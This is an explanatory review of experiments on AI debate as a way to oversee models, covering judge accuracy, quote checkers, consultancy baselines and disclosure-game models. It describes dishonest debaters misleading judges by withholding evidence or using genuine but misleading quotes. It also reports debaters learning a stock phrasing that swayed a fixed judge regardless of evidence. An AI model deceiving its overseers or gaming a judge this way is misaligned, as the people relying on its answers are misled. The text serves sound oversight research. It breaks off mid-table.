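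Judges did respond to the arguments, but partly for bad reasons. Every ten extra words in the argument for an answer made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose it, and every additional extract made them 4.2 points more likely. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result. Half of the judges' answers in the full condition came within 57 seconds, and in pilot trials accuracy barely changed between limits of 60 and 120 seconds. Parrish and colleagues thought judges might have needed rebuttals, since nobody had pointed out the flaws in the misleading arguments.

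### Adding a round of rebuttals

To test this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to attack the existing arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They also chose their judges more carefully, recruiting 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges answered each question after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, with up to five minutes with the story each time. For comparison, they also answered questions with the extracts but no arguments.

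Judges could abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining the better choice for anyone less than 60 percent sure. Judges turned out to be more confident than expected, so Parrish and colleagues raised this threshold to 75 percent. The judges' second answers came out as follows:

| Threshold for answering | What judges saw with the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Extracts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
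| 60% sure | Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Extracts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Arguments and rebuttals made no statistically significant difference to how often judges were right when they gave an answer. With the lower threshold, the share of correct answers was 72.8 percent before the rebuttals and 72.2 percent after. With the higher threshold, it rose from 60.6 to 64.7 percent, but it also rose 3.4 points for judges who saw no arguments.

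The quality of the writing did not obviously explain the poor result. Members of the research team reread four stories and rated the arguments and rebuttals for each side above 7 out of 10 on average. They found that at least 85 percent of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they attacked. But some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, so even a good rebuttal couldn't show that either was false.

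The judges also needed debaters less than a judge who can't see the text would. With the lower threshold, judges who had only the story and extracts were right about 81 percent of the time when they gave an answer. The debaters could help only with the remaining mistakes, and their misleading arguments could introduce new ones.

### The 2023 protocol

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who had to rely on the debaters. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. No one judged more than one question about the same story. Michael and colleagues used only questions from the hard subset that all the unhurried readers had agreed on and that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

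A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and says how likely each answer is to be correct.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge reads the statements, gives new probabilities and can write up to 750 characters of questions or comments. The debaters see all of this. The judge then either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
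4. In the next round, debater A writes first and debater B replies. The judge receives both speeches together.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge stops. The judge's last probabilities are the verdict.

Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, or about 125 words. Up to 250 of those characters could be verified quotes, which Michael and colleagues call certified quotes. The judge saw these highlighted in yellow. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 500 characters per round, or 1.8 percent of a typical story.

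Michael and colleagues chose most of these rules after pilot trials. They made the opening statements simultaneous so that the first speaker couldn't frame the debate. Simultaneous openings also force a dishonest debater to invent a convincing account before seeing the honest one. Later rounds were sequential because the judge could follow them more easily. Debaters sometimes couldn't fit a complete argument within shorter character limits, and they didn't always use the extra space that longer limits allowed.

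The pilots also showed why the judge should decide when to stop. In some trials the judge couldn't speak, and the debate ended when both debaters agreed to stop. They often stopped too soon, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. The judge might still have a basic misunderstanding that neither debater knew about.

Michael and colleagues dropped the original proposal's rule that a debater caught lying should automatically lose. Their honest debaters sometimes misread the story and said false things by accident. Judges only had to estimate which answer the question writer had marked as correct, but they still usually ruled against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

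### When another round is worth the penalty

The judge's score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50 percent scores −1. A judge who is 90 percent sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. Over many debates, judges do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe.

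Suppose a judge is 99.5 percent sure of an answer, and this confidence is justified. If the judge stops now, the expected score, leaving aside earlier penalties, is

0.995 × log₂(0.995) + 0.005 × log₂(0.005) ≈ −0.045.

At best, another round would make the judge certain and raise the expected score to 0. That gain of 0.045 is smaller than the 0.05 penalty, so the judge should stop.

A judge who is 90 percent sure has an expected score of −0.469. If one more round would raise the judge's justified confidence to 92 percent, the expected score would rise to −0.402. This gain of 0.067 is larger than the penalty, so the judge should continue. Under this scoring rule, judges therefore do best to continue until they are almost certain or the debaters have nothing useful left to add.

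Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length. With a length penalty, a debater who expected to lose could have improved their score by losing faster.

These scores only affected the participants' positions on leaderboards. Judges received hourly pay whatever they scored.

### Accuracy, length and evidence

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions. In some, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, replaced the human experts, but the judges were always human.

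| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, a difference that is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the *p*-value rose to 0.0487, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because they introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over that time.

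The highest accuracy anyone could expect was about 92.5 percent, because the debaters considered some questions ambiguous and some official answers wrong. In one case, the story gave two doctors' specialties as medicine and surgery, but the official answer was that their specialties were unknown.

Debates lasted 68 percent as many rounds as consultancies, but debaters wrote more in each round, at 1,319 characters against 1,004 for consultants. Multiplying by the average number of rounds gives about 3,560 characters per debate and 4,020 per consultancy, so the judge had only about 11 percent less expert text to read in a debate. A debate was about an eighth as long as the story.

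Debate reduced the amount of quoted evidence much more. Judges saw about 3.5 percent of the story in a debate and 5.8 percent in a consultancy, so debates needed 61 percent as much evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can't trust a lone consultant's claims and so ask for more quotes. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent doesn't refute it.

A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer 50 percent would have scored −1. Judges of human debates did slightly better than this on average. Judges in the other three settings did worse, because they lost more points to penalties and confident mistakes than they gained from what they learned. Judges of human debates were overconfident too, and were right only 88 percent of the time when they were at least 95 percent sure.

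### GPT-4 as a debater

With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted much less than people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3 percent for human debaters. Judges also rated its responses to its opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people.

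GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13 percent of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the correct answer, at 74 percent. They could often catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to make a good case for the other side, but when it was honest they had no lie to catch and remained unsure. Michael and colleagues note that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it a weaker liar.

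They see a promising trend in these results. Replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human experts raised accuracy in debate from 78 to 84 percent and lowered it in consultancy from 80 to 74 percent. If the trend continued, debate would become more useful as AI systems became more persuasive. But neither change was statistically significant on its own, and people differ from GPT-4 in ways other than skill.

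### Where judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues examined the human sessions in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and often found several causes for one mistake. Judging by the reported accuracies, there were about 25 mistakes in each format, so each percentage below represents only a few sessions.

In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancies, or about 13, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues give an example from the spy story "The Cool War", which they chose because it shows the difference between the formats especially clearly. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet spy, sold weapons to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

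The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater showed that Pashkov later took an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car, which led to their arrest. After three rounds, the judge was 99 percent sure of the correct answer.

In the consultancy, a consultant defended the wrong answer with the same line from Pashkov. When the judge asked what evidence an opposing debater would use, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and said the other answer would be a "tough sell". The consultant's verified quotes were genuine, but the consultant omitted the important one, about the invoice in the car. After 11 speeches from the consultant, the judge assigned the wrong answer a 60 percent probability, having lost about half a point in penalties for extra rounds.

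A persistent judge can sometimes overcome this. In another consultancy, the consultant argued that people in the story had their bodies altered mainly to gain superhuman powers. The judge kept asking for the text between particular quotes, until the consultant had to reveal a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by accepting the alterations and working on other planets. The judge chose the correct answer, but Michael and colleagues describe this as unusual. It also required a judge who could guess where the missing evidence might be.

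In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. This happened in 46 percent of the mistakes, or about 11 debates. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to become rarer as debaters improve, but acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

Judges also stopped too early in 33 percent of the mistaken debates. In 25 percent they stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could respond to the other, and in another 8 percent immediately after changing their minds. One judge said they wouldn't normally decide after one round, then assigned 70 percent to the wrong answer. The scoring rule gave them little reason to stop there, because at 70 percent another round is worth the penalty if it raises justified confidence to about 74 percent. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges also wanted to save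 their own time and effort, which the formula didn't include.

They suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind, or giving judges stronger incentives to be right, but they haven't tested either. Bowman, a co-author of all three studies, is less optimistic in his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He says the 84 percent took many months of intensive effort and thinks there may be few simple ways left to raise accuracy on these questions.

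### Why the results changed between 2022 and 2023

The three experiments used questions from the same dataset, but almost everything else changed:

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Open-ended (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes per judgement | Debaters' quotes only |
| Length | One argument each | One argument and one rebuttal each | Until the judge stops |
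| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly experienced competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | Participants who also debated |
| Comparison | Story and extracts, no arguments | Story and extracts, no arguments | One expert, wrong half the time |

Michael and colleagues point to the first three differences. Judges who can skim the story may pay little attention to the arguments, while judges who can't see it have to use them. A judge who can ask questions can clear up a misunderstanding that might otherwise decide the debate. When another round is always possible, a debater who lies may have to defend the lie later, whereas nobody had to defend a rebuttal in the 2022 experiments.

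The error analysis gives some support to the last explanation, since a quarter of the mistaken debates ended before any rebuttal. But a later paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges of trained AI debaters were equally accurate after one turn and after two. People may use a second turn differently from those models, so this doesn't settle whether the longer debates helped in 2023.

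The participants could also explain part of the change. The 2023 debaters were used to answering an opponent under pressure, and everyone received feedback after each debate and discussed their mistakes in group sessions. Judges varied widely in skill. The two best judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90 percent of the time. A protocol that works with these judges might work less well with crowdworkers.

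The different baselines make the results even harder to compare. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped a judge who already had the story and extracts selected for both answers. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing experts were better than one who might be lying. Debate could fail the first test and pass the second even if the arguments were equally useful in both.

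In the 2023 study, the opponent may have helped mainly by supplying quotes that a dishonest consultant would have left out. This would fit the 2022 finding that extracts helped and arguments didn't, and the finding that missing evidence was the most common cause of error in consultancies. But judges who can't see the story may need the debaters' explanations to make sense of short quotes. An experimenter could test this by hiding the story and showing some judges the whole debate and others only the quotes from both sides. Michael and colleagues didn't include a quotes-only condition, so we can't tell how much of debate's 10-point advantage came from the evidence and how much from the argument.

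## Language models with a quote checker

In the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 was a poor debater, and judges did no better with two copies of it than with one. Khan and colleagues got better results in 2024 with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version. They again hid the story from the judges, but they fixed the number of rounds and used both people and language models as judges.

The experiments ran between November 2023 and January 2024. Models have since become far more capable, so the weaknesses in AI judges described here are those of GPT-4-Turbo and other models from that time.

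### Three rounds and 900 words

A debate between two copies of a model went as follows:

1. Both debaters read the story, the question and the two answers. Each writes an opening statement for its assigned answer without seeing the other's.
2. Both read the opening statements, then criticise each other's case simultaneously.
3. Both read the criticisms, then reply to them simultaneously.
4. The judge reads the whole transcript and chooses an answer.

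Each statement could be up to 150 words long, so with two debaters and three rounds, the judge read at most 2 × 3 × 150 = 900 words. Consultants could write 300 words per round, for the same total. The prompts asked debaters for about 100 words per statement, and GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to that, so a typical debate was closer to 600 words.

Both debaters received the same instructions, apart from the answer to defend. Khan and colleagues had tried giving the dishonest debater advice on deception. Judges became more accurate, but usually because that debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. Separate advice for the dishonest debater also can't be used when nobody knows in advance which answer is wrong.

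In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each debater's statement. Another copy of the model, which had no access to the story, compared each draft with a placeholder reply that only claimed the other answer was right. The debater used the draft that this copy rated most convincing. Khan and colleagues call this best-of-16 sampling. It makes debaters more persuasive without further training, and the selection can be done without knowing the correct answer.

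### How the checker works

A program checks the debaters' quotes as follows:

1. The debater puts a tag around each passage it claims to quote.
2. The program removes the punctuation from the quote and the story and converts both to lower case.
3. It searches the story for the exact wording of the quote.
4. If it finds a match, it labels the quote verified. Otherwise, it labels the quote unverified.
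5. The judge receives the labelled transcript, with an instruction to trust only verified quotes.

The program doesn't check text that a debater puts in quotation marks without a tag, and the judge has to treat that text as unverified. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

One of the stories is about Paul, an alien visiting Tangier to find new sources of meat. The first quote below comes from the story, and the second is an invented variation:

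| Quote | Text the program searches for | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Humanoid flesh is considered quite a delicacy." | humanoid flesh is considered quite a delicacy | Verified |
| "Human flesh is considered quite a delicacy." | human flesh is considered quite a delicacy | Unverified |

A quote fails the test if a single word is changed, so an honest debater who miscopies one word gets the same label as one who invents a whole passage. The test ignores punctuation, so a debater could turn a question into a statement by replacing the question mark with a full stop, and the quote would still be verified.

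The label also doesn't show who said the quoted words. In a debate about why Paul is in Tangier, the dishonest debater claimed that he was looking for places to send thrill-seeking tourists. Its quote from the story was accurate, but the speaker was the narrator, another alien. The honest debater pointed this out and repeated Paul's line about meat in all three rounds. The human judge noticed that neither quote named its speaker, then leaned towards the wrong answer with 55 percent confidence.

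The honest debater could have settled the dispute by starting its quote one line earlier. That line contains the question Paul is answering, followed by the words "I asked him".

### Accuracy with and without debate

Khan and colleagues tested four conditions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and three with human judges. For people who could read the story, they used the accuracy Pang and colleagues had reported for the hard questions in QuALITY.

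| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, debate closed about 62 percent of the gap between guessing and reading the story: (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 0.62. On a larger set of 400 questions, it closed 60 percent.

People came close to the 89 percent accuracy of readers with the full story. Those readers would probably have scored higher on the questions in this study, because Khan and colleagues used only questions that all the unhurried readers had answered correctly. The 60 percent for people without help also comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

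The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgements by 21 people on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people and kept those who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well. They made this selection without the answer key, because supervisors won't have one for the questions debate is meant for.

Debate's lead over consultancy was 10 percentage points with human judges, the same as Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters. The lead was 22 points with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but GPT-4-Turbo tended to choose whichever answer the consultant argued for. The human comparison is therefore the better guide to how much an opponent helps.

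People were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues dropped every verdict in which the judge was less than 75 percent sure, they kept 65 percent of the questions, and accuracy rose to 94 percent. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95 and 98 percent, but it greatly increases the total work of judging, since up to six people have to read a debate about each question.

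### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested what the quotes contributed by running one version in which debaters could argue but not quote, and another in which they could only quote. GPT-4-Turbo judged both. Accuracy fell without quotes because a dishonest debater could invent any story that suited its answer. They therefore limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence.

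Accuracy was much higher with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. It was also higher with quotes alone in consultancy. The explanations debaters wrote around their quotes therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. This fits the 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which extracts improved accuracy but arguments didn't.

Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because a bare list of quotes is less natural to read and less like the way people use language models. Only GPT-4-Turbo judged this test, so it is unknown whether people would also do better without the arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes. But in the Tangier debate, a judge with only the two quotes could not have known that the speaker was in dispute.

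A checker is also useless if the judge ignores its labels, and early versions of the AI judge ignored them. Khan and colleagues took finished transcripts for 150 questions and relabelled one side's verified quotes as unverified. With the original instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed the same whichever side's quotes they relabelled.

They then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels more fully and to make the judge consider, before deciding, whether verified quotes supported each argument. After that, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes were labeled unverified and low when the honest debater's were. A judge that follows these instructions will turn against an honest debater who misquotes, so honest debaters need to copy quotes carefully to win.

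### Extra rounds

Khan and colleagues tested debates of one to six rounds on 400 questions. AI judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates but did not improve, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, became significantly less accurate after two rounds.

This result is surprising because a longer debate gives the honest debater more chances to answer objections. Khan and colleagues suggest that dishonest debaters became more persuasive as the debate went on because honest debaters often failed to find the best quotes. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated how convincing drafts were against the placeholder reply, its ratings fell in later rounds for the wrong answer and rose for the right one. A placeholder can't expose a weak argument or introduce a misleading quote, so the trend may be different against a real opponent.

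Consultancy improved with extra rounds, as both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive. In these tests, another AI model questioned the consultant after each round, and Khan and colleagues think the questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

Khan and colleagues still used three rounds for their main experiments. The first introduces each case, the second criticises it and the third allows a defence. They also wanted human judges to have two chances to ask questions, and knew that judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had often stopped too early. None of the 16 people in the survey said they usually decided after the first round, and seven said that more than three rounds would be useful. Khan and colleagues didn't test whether extra rounds would have made these people more accurate.

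### Long arguments and swapped positions

Khan and colleagues set the strict word limit because of early trials in which their improved debaters won more often but also wrote longer arguments. As a result, the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments were any better.

They tested this with a tournament between six debaters. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each played with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, on 291 questions. The debaters with longer targets won more often, so GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, favoured longer arguments. This preference could decide the verdict in a debate where one side could write more.

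Asking for a certain length wasn't enough to prevent this, because Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt requested. The program therefore generated three times as many drafts as it needed and rejected any with fewer than 70 or more than 150 words. If too few remained, it used rejected drafts and cut short any that were too long.

People judged debates with 86 to 92 percent accuracy across all the pilot trials, though the debate settings varied widely. One trial compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Each pilot used different questions and often different prompts or models, so this range is weak evidence about the effect of length alone. But it suggests that people could judge these debates well under a variety of rules.

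AI judges were also sensitive to which answer came first. Khan and colleagues showed each judge the same transcript twice, swapping the positions of answers A and B and their arguments the second time. The judge sometimes chose a different answer after the swap. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias. In debates, GPT-4-Turbo's bias was similar to people's, but it sometimes reversed its verdict while being over 98 percent confident.

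They dealt with this by averaging accuracy over both orders. A judge that always chose answer A would be right in exactly one of the two orders, and so would score 50 percent. Averaging removes the bias from the measured accuracy, but it doesn't make an individual verdict reliable. Someone using a single verdict to supervise an AI system would still need a rule for when the two orders disagree.

The debaters' instructions left out the names and letters that would appear in the transcript, so that nothing in an argument depended on its position and the swap didn't require running every debate again. Only the judge does the work twice, whereas the 2018 remedy for turn order requires two separate games.

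### When judges ask questions

People judged two versions of each protocol. In the interactive version of debate, they could question the debaters after each round. In the static version, they read a finished transcript. Their accuracy was the same in both. AI judges were less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo asked questions for them.

Khan and colleagues were surprised, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Michael and colleagues had also considered these exchanges important in their debates. One possible reason for the difference is that the debaters were weakest at choosing evidence, and a judge who can't see the story doesn't know which quote is missing.

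People's mistakes give some support to this. Khan and colleagues read all 161 judgements in which a person chose the wrong answer and recorded what went wrong, often listing more than one cause per mistake. In 67 percent of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. It often missed a passage that would have proved its case, or repeated an old quote when it needed a new one. In 26 percent, it failed to answer its opponent properly, and in 26 percent, the right answer was hard to prove with quotes. The debater was not always at fault in these last cases, because some answers have to be inferred from the whole story.

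In 25 percent of the debates they judged wrongly, judges had missed or misread something. In consultancy, the main problem was again that judges couldn't get the important evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 74 percent of their mistakes. An opponent largely removes this problem, but only if it knows which passage to quote.

### More persuasive debaters

If honest debaters lose because they choose poor quotes, better debaters should make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 debaters of varying strength, using several language models and different numbers of drafts. They rated them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

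1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had an average rating of 141, against 0 for Claude 2.1 with a single draft, which means it should win about 69 percent of their debates. Each debater defended both answers to every question, so the rating measured persuasiveness without rewarding a debater for getting the easier side.

Stronger debaters gained more than weaker ones from defending the correct answer, so the judge was right more often when two copies of a strong debater argued. Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker models than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotes.

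In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned to argue well for correct answers, so searching through more drafts mainly helped them argue better for wrong ones. In a debate, the honest side can also search through more drafts.

The size of the benefit depended on which model selected the drafts. When GPT-4-Base, which lacks GPT-4-Turbo's training to follow instructions, selected drafts for a GPT-4-Turbo judge, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with debater strength. The main result therefore comes from a favourable case, in which the same model selected the arguments and judged them.

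### One turn and a trained judge

Searching through drafts does not change the debater. In Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by contrast, the debaters and the judge were versions of Claude 2 that learned from the debates.

Each debater made only one statement and never saw its opponent's. Earlier attempts at the company had failed because models didn't engage with each other over several rounds. Radhakrishnan hoped the debaters could still answer the most obvious objections in advance.

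After each debate, one debater received the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers as its reward, and the other received the negative of that difference. At the same time, the judge learned to predict the correct answers from the arguments. A second judge learned from the same questions without seeing any arguments.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Judge without arguments |
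|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

These figures come from 500 questions that neither judge had trained on. The judge with arguments started 5.9 points ahead and finished 10.7 points ahead. Debate contributed much more in the study by Khan and colleagues, where it raised the judge's accuracy from 48 percent without help to 76 percent, close to the final 77.7 percent here.

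In early runs with a fixed judge, debaters learned to open their case for a wrong answer by saying that the other answer might seem right at first glance. This phrasing swayed the judge regardless of the evidence. Training the judge alongside the debaters also removed this problem, but it requires questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, although there was one in the tournament with 20 debaters.

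Radhakrishnan's quote rules were similar to those of Khan and colleagues, but debaters could quote as much as they wanted. Radhakrishnan never had to impose a limit because the amount quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

One of the published transcripts shows how a strict checker can hurt an honest debater who has only one turn. The question is where a character called Dan took his companion, and the correct answer is a prison. The dishonest debater argued for a time machine factory, and the checker verified all its quotes. The honest debater's most important quote describes the characters' vehicle passing through a barred door, but the checker labelled it unverified. The checker gave this label even for harmless copying errors, and the debater had no second turn in which to correct one. In the three-round protocol, debaters see the labels after each round and can quote the passage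 again.

### Training debaters without the answer key

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tests whether training debaters only to win also makes a judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model with openly available weights, trained to debate over two turns in which both sides speak simultaneously. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. It didn't learn from the new debates, and the debaters' training didn't use the correct answers.

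Before it learned from human verdicts, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time, although they were right only half the time. Afterwards, it agreed with fully trained consultants about half the time, which made consultancy a harder baseline to beat.

The debaters learned by comparing alternative speeches. At each turn, one debater wrote two speeches for the same answer, and the program continued the debate from both. Two turns therefore produced four complete debates. Suppose the first opening speech led to debates in which the judge gave the debater's answer probabilities of 80 and 60 percent, and the second led to probabilities of 50 and 30 percent. Their scores are the averages, 0.70 and 0.40. The program then calculated how strongly the model should prefer the first:

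1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.70 − 0.40))) = 0.89.

Training pushed the model towards this 89 percent preference. The preference would have been weaker if one speech had been only slightly better than the other, so the model learned more from large differences than from small ones.

Arnesen and colleagues tested their debaters on 433 questions. The fully trained debater won 67 percent of its debates against versions from other stages of training, up from 31 percent before this stage. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points. The trained debater's speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words, so in learning to persuade this judge, it had also learned to present more evidence. Accuracy rose with debater skill on both easier and harder questions, but judges were right on 82.5 percent of the easier ones and only 65.7 percent of the harder ones.

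Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. They quoted less, though the data on this were noisy, and 98 percent of what the final version quoted in its second speech had already appeared in quotes in its first. Their success also depended on the particular judge. When GPT-4o judged the same models, its ranking of debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, but its ranking of consultants had a correlation of only 0.51.

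To separate the effects of hearing both sides and of arguing with an opponent, Arnesen and colleagues added two versions of consultancy:

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A separate consultancy for each answer, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both consultancies in one transcript | 75% |
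| Debate | Both sides, with each able to answer the other | 77% |

Debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy shrank to 2 points once the judge could read a case for each answer, even though the consultants never saw each other's speeches. Even those 2 points may not come from rebuttals, because the debaters and consultants had trained under different rules. The judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, which also suggests that it gained little from the debaters' replies to each other.

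This agrees with the round-count test by Khan and colleagues, and with what Elasky and colleagues found when they removed rebuttals. An opponent is still needed to supply the evidence that a dishonest consultant leaves out. In these experiments, two independent cases with verified quotes gave the AI judges most of that evidence.

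## True evidence that misleads: models of selective disclosure

A verified quote can be accurate and still give a false picture of its source, so a dishonest debater can mislead without inventing anything. "Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes", the 2022 paper that introduced DeepMind's GopherCite model, warns that a claim with supporting evidence can still be false.

### Two genuine quotes, two answers

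Suppose a hidden story contains this invented passage:

> On Monday the engineer wrote that the bridge was safe for lorries. The mayor read her letter aloud, and the drivers cheered. On Thursday she wrote that no lorry should cross, explaining that she had inspected the wrong bridge on Monday.

The debate is about whether the engineer's final view was that lorries could use the bridge, and the correct answer is no. The dishonest debater quotes "the bridge was safe for lorries" (31 characters), and the honest debater quotes "no lorry should cross" (21 characters). The checker verifies both quotes, but the judge can't tell which one gives her final view.

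To settle the matter, the honest debater has to show that the favourable statement dates from Monday and that the engineer later withdrew it. This requires quoting the whole first sentence (66 characters) and the whole last one (61). The total of 127 characters is about four times the length of the misleading quote, and about half of the 250 characters each debater could quote per turn in the 2023 human debates.

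The honest debater could save 66 characters by quoting only the last sentence and explaining in its own words that the opponent's quote comes from the Monday letter, but the judge would have to trust that claim unless the opponent accepts it. In a real story, the two sentences might also be pages apart, and the honest debater would have to remember that the second one exists.

### When opposed interests are enough

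Economists have studied this problem in games where informed parties can withhold facts but not invent them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between such parties brings out everything the decision-maker needs to know. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) follows them in defining a verifiable message as a set of possible states of the world that includes the true one. A message can be vague but not false. If a drug cured three of five patients, its maker can say "three" or "at least two", but not "at least four".

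A sophisticated judge doesn't need a second party. When the maker says "at least two", the judge assumes the number is two, because a maker with better results would have reported them. The maker then does better by saying "three". This works only if the judge knows what the maker could have proved and what the maker wants the judge to believe.

An unsophisticated judge takes "at least two" at face value and might settle on 3.5, the average of two, three, four and five. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition doesn't generally solve this problem. A second firm that also profits from the drug would have no reason to correct the estimate. But competition can work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever the judge is wrong, one of them gains by correcting the error. A rival who wants a low estimate would answer "at most three", which lowers the judge's estimate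 to 2.5. The maker would then reply "at least three", leaving three as the only possibility.

Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can also help an unsophisticated judge when the judge is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. Debate relies instead on the parties having directly opposed interests. It meets this condition better than most markets do, because the two debaters defend different answers and are scored against each other. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) shows that competition between firms doesn't necessarily protect consumers who read too little into a firm's silence.

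However, opposed interests aren't enough. The party who would gain from a correction must know the missing fact, be able to prove it, and have room to do so. Honest debaters often fail to find the right passage, as the errors in the 2023 and 2024 experiments show, and length limits restrict what they can prove. A judge may also read more into a quote than the checker has verified. For example, the checker can confirm that the engineer wrote "The bridge was safe for lorries" on Monday, but the judge may wrongly take this as her final view.

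### Five facts and time for two

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a judge who doesn't have time to hear every relevant fact. Five facts bear on a decision, and each favours one of two debaters. The correct decision is the one that at least three facts support. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible states, all equally important. Both debaters know all five facts and can prove any that favour them, but they can't lie or present facts that favour the other side.

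Glazer and Rubinstein allow the judge to hear only two facts and look for the rule that produces the fewest wrong decisions. If the judge could hear three, one debater would be enough, because the judge could ask for three favourable facts and decide against a debater who couldn't provide them.

| Procedure | A best rule | States decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|
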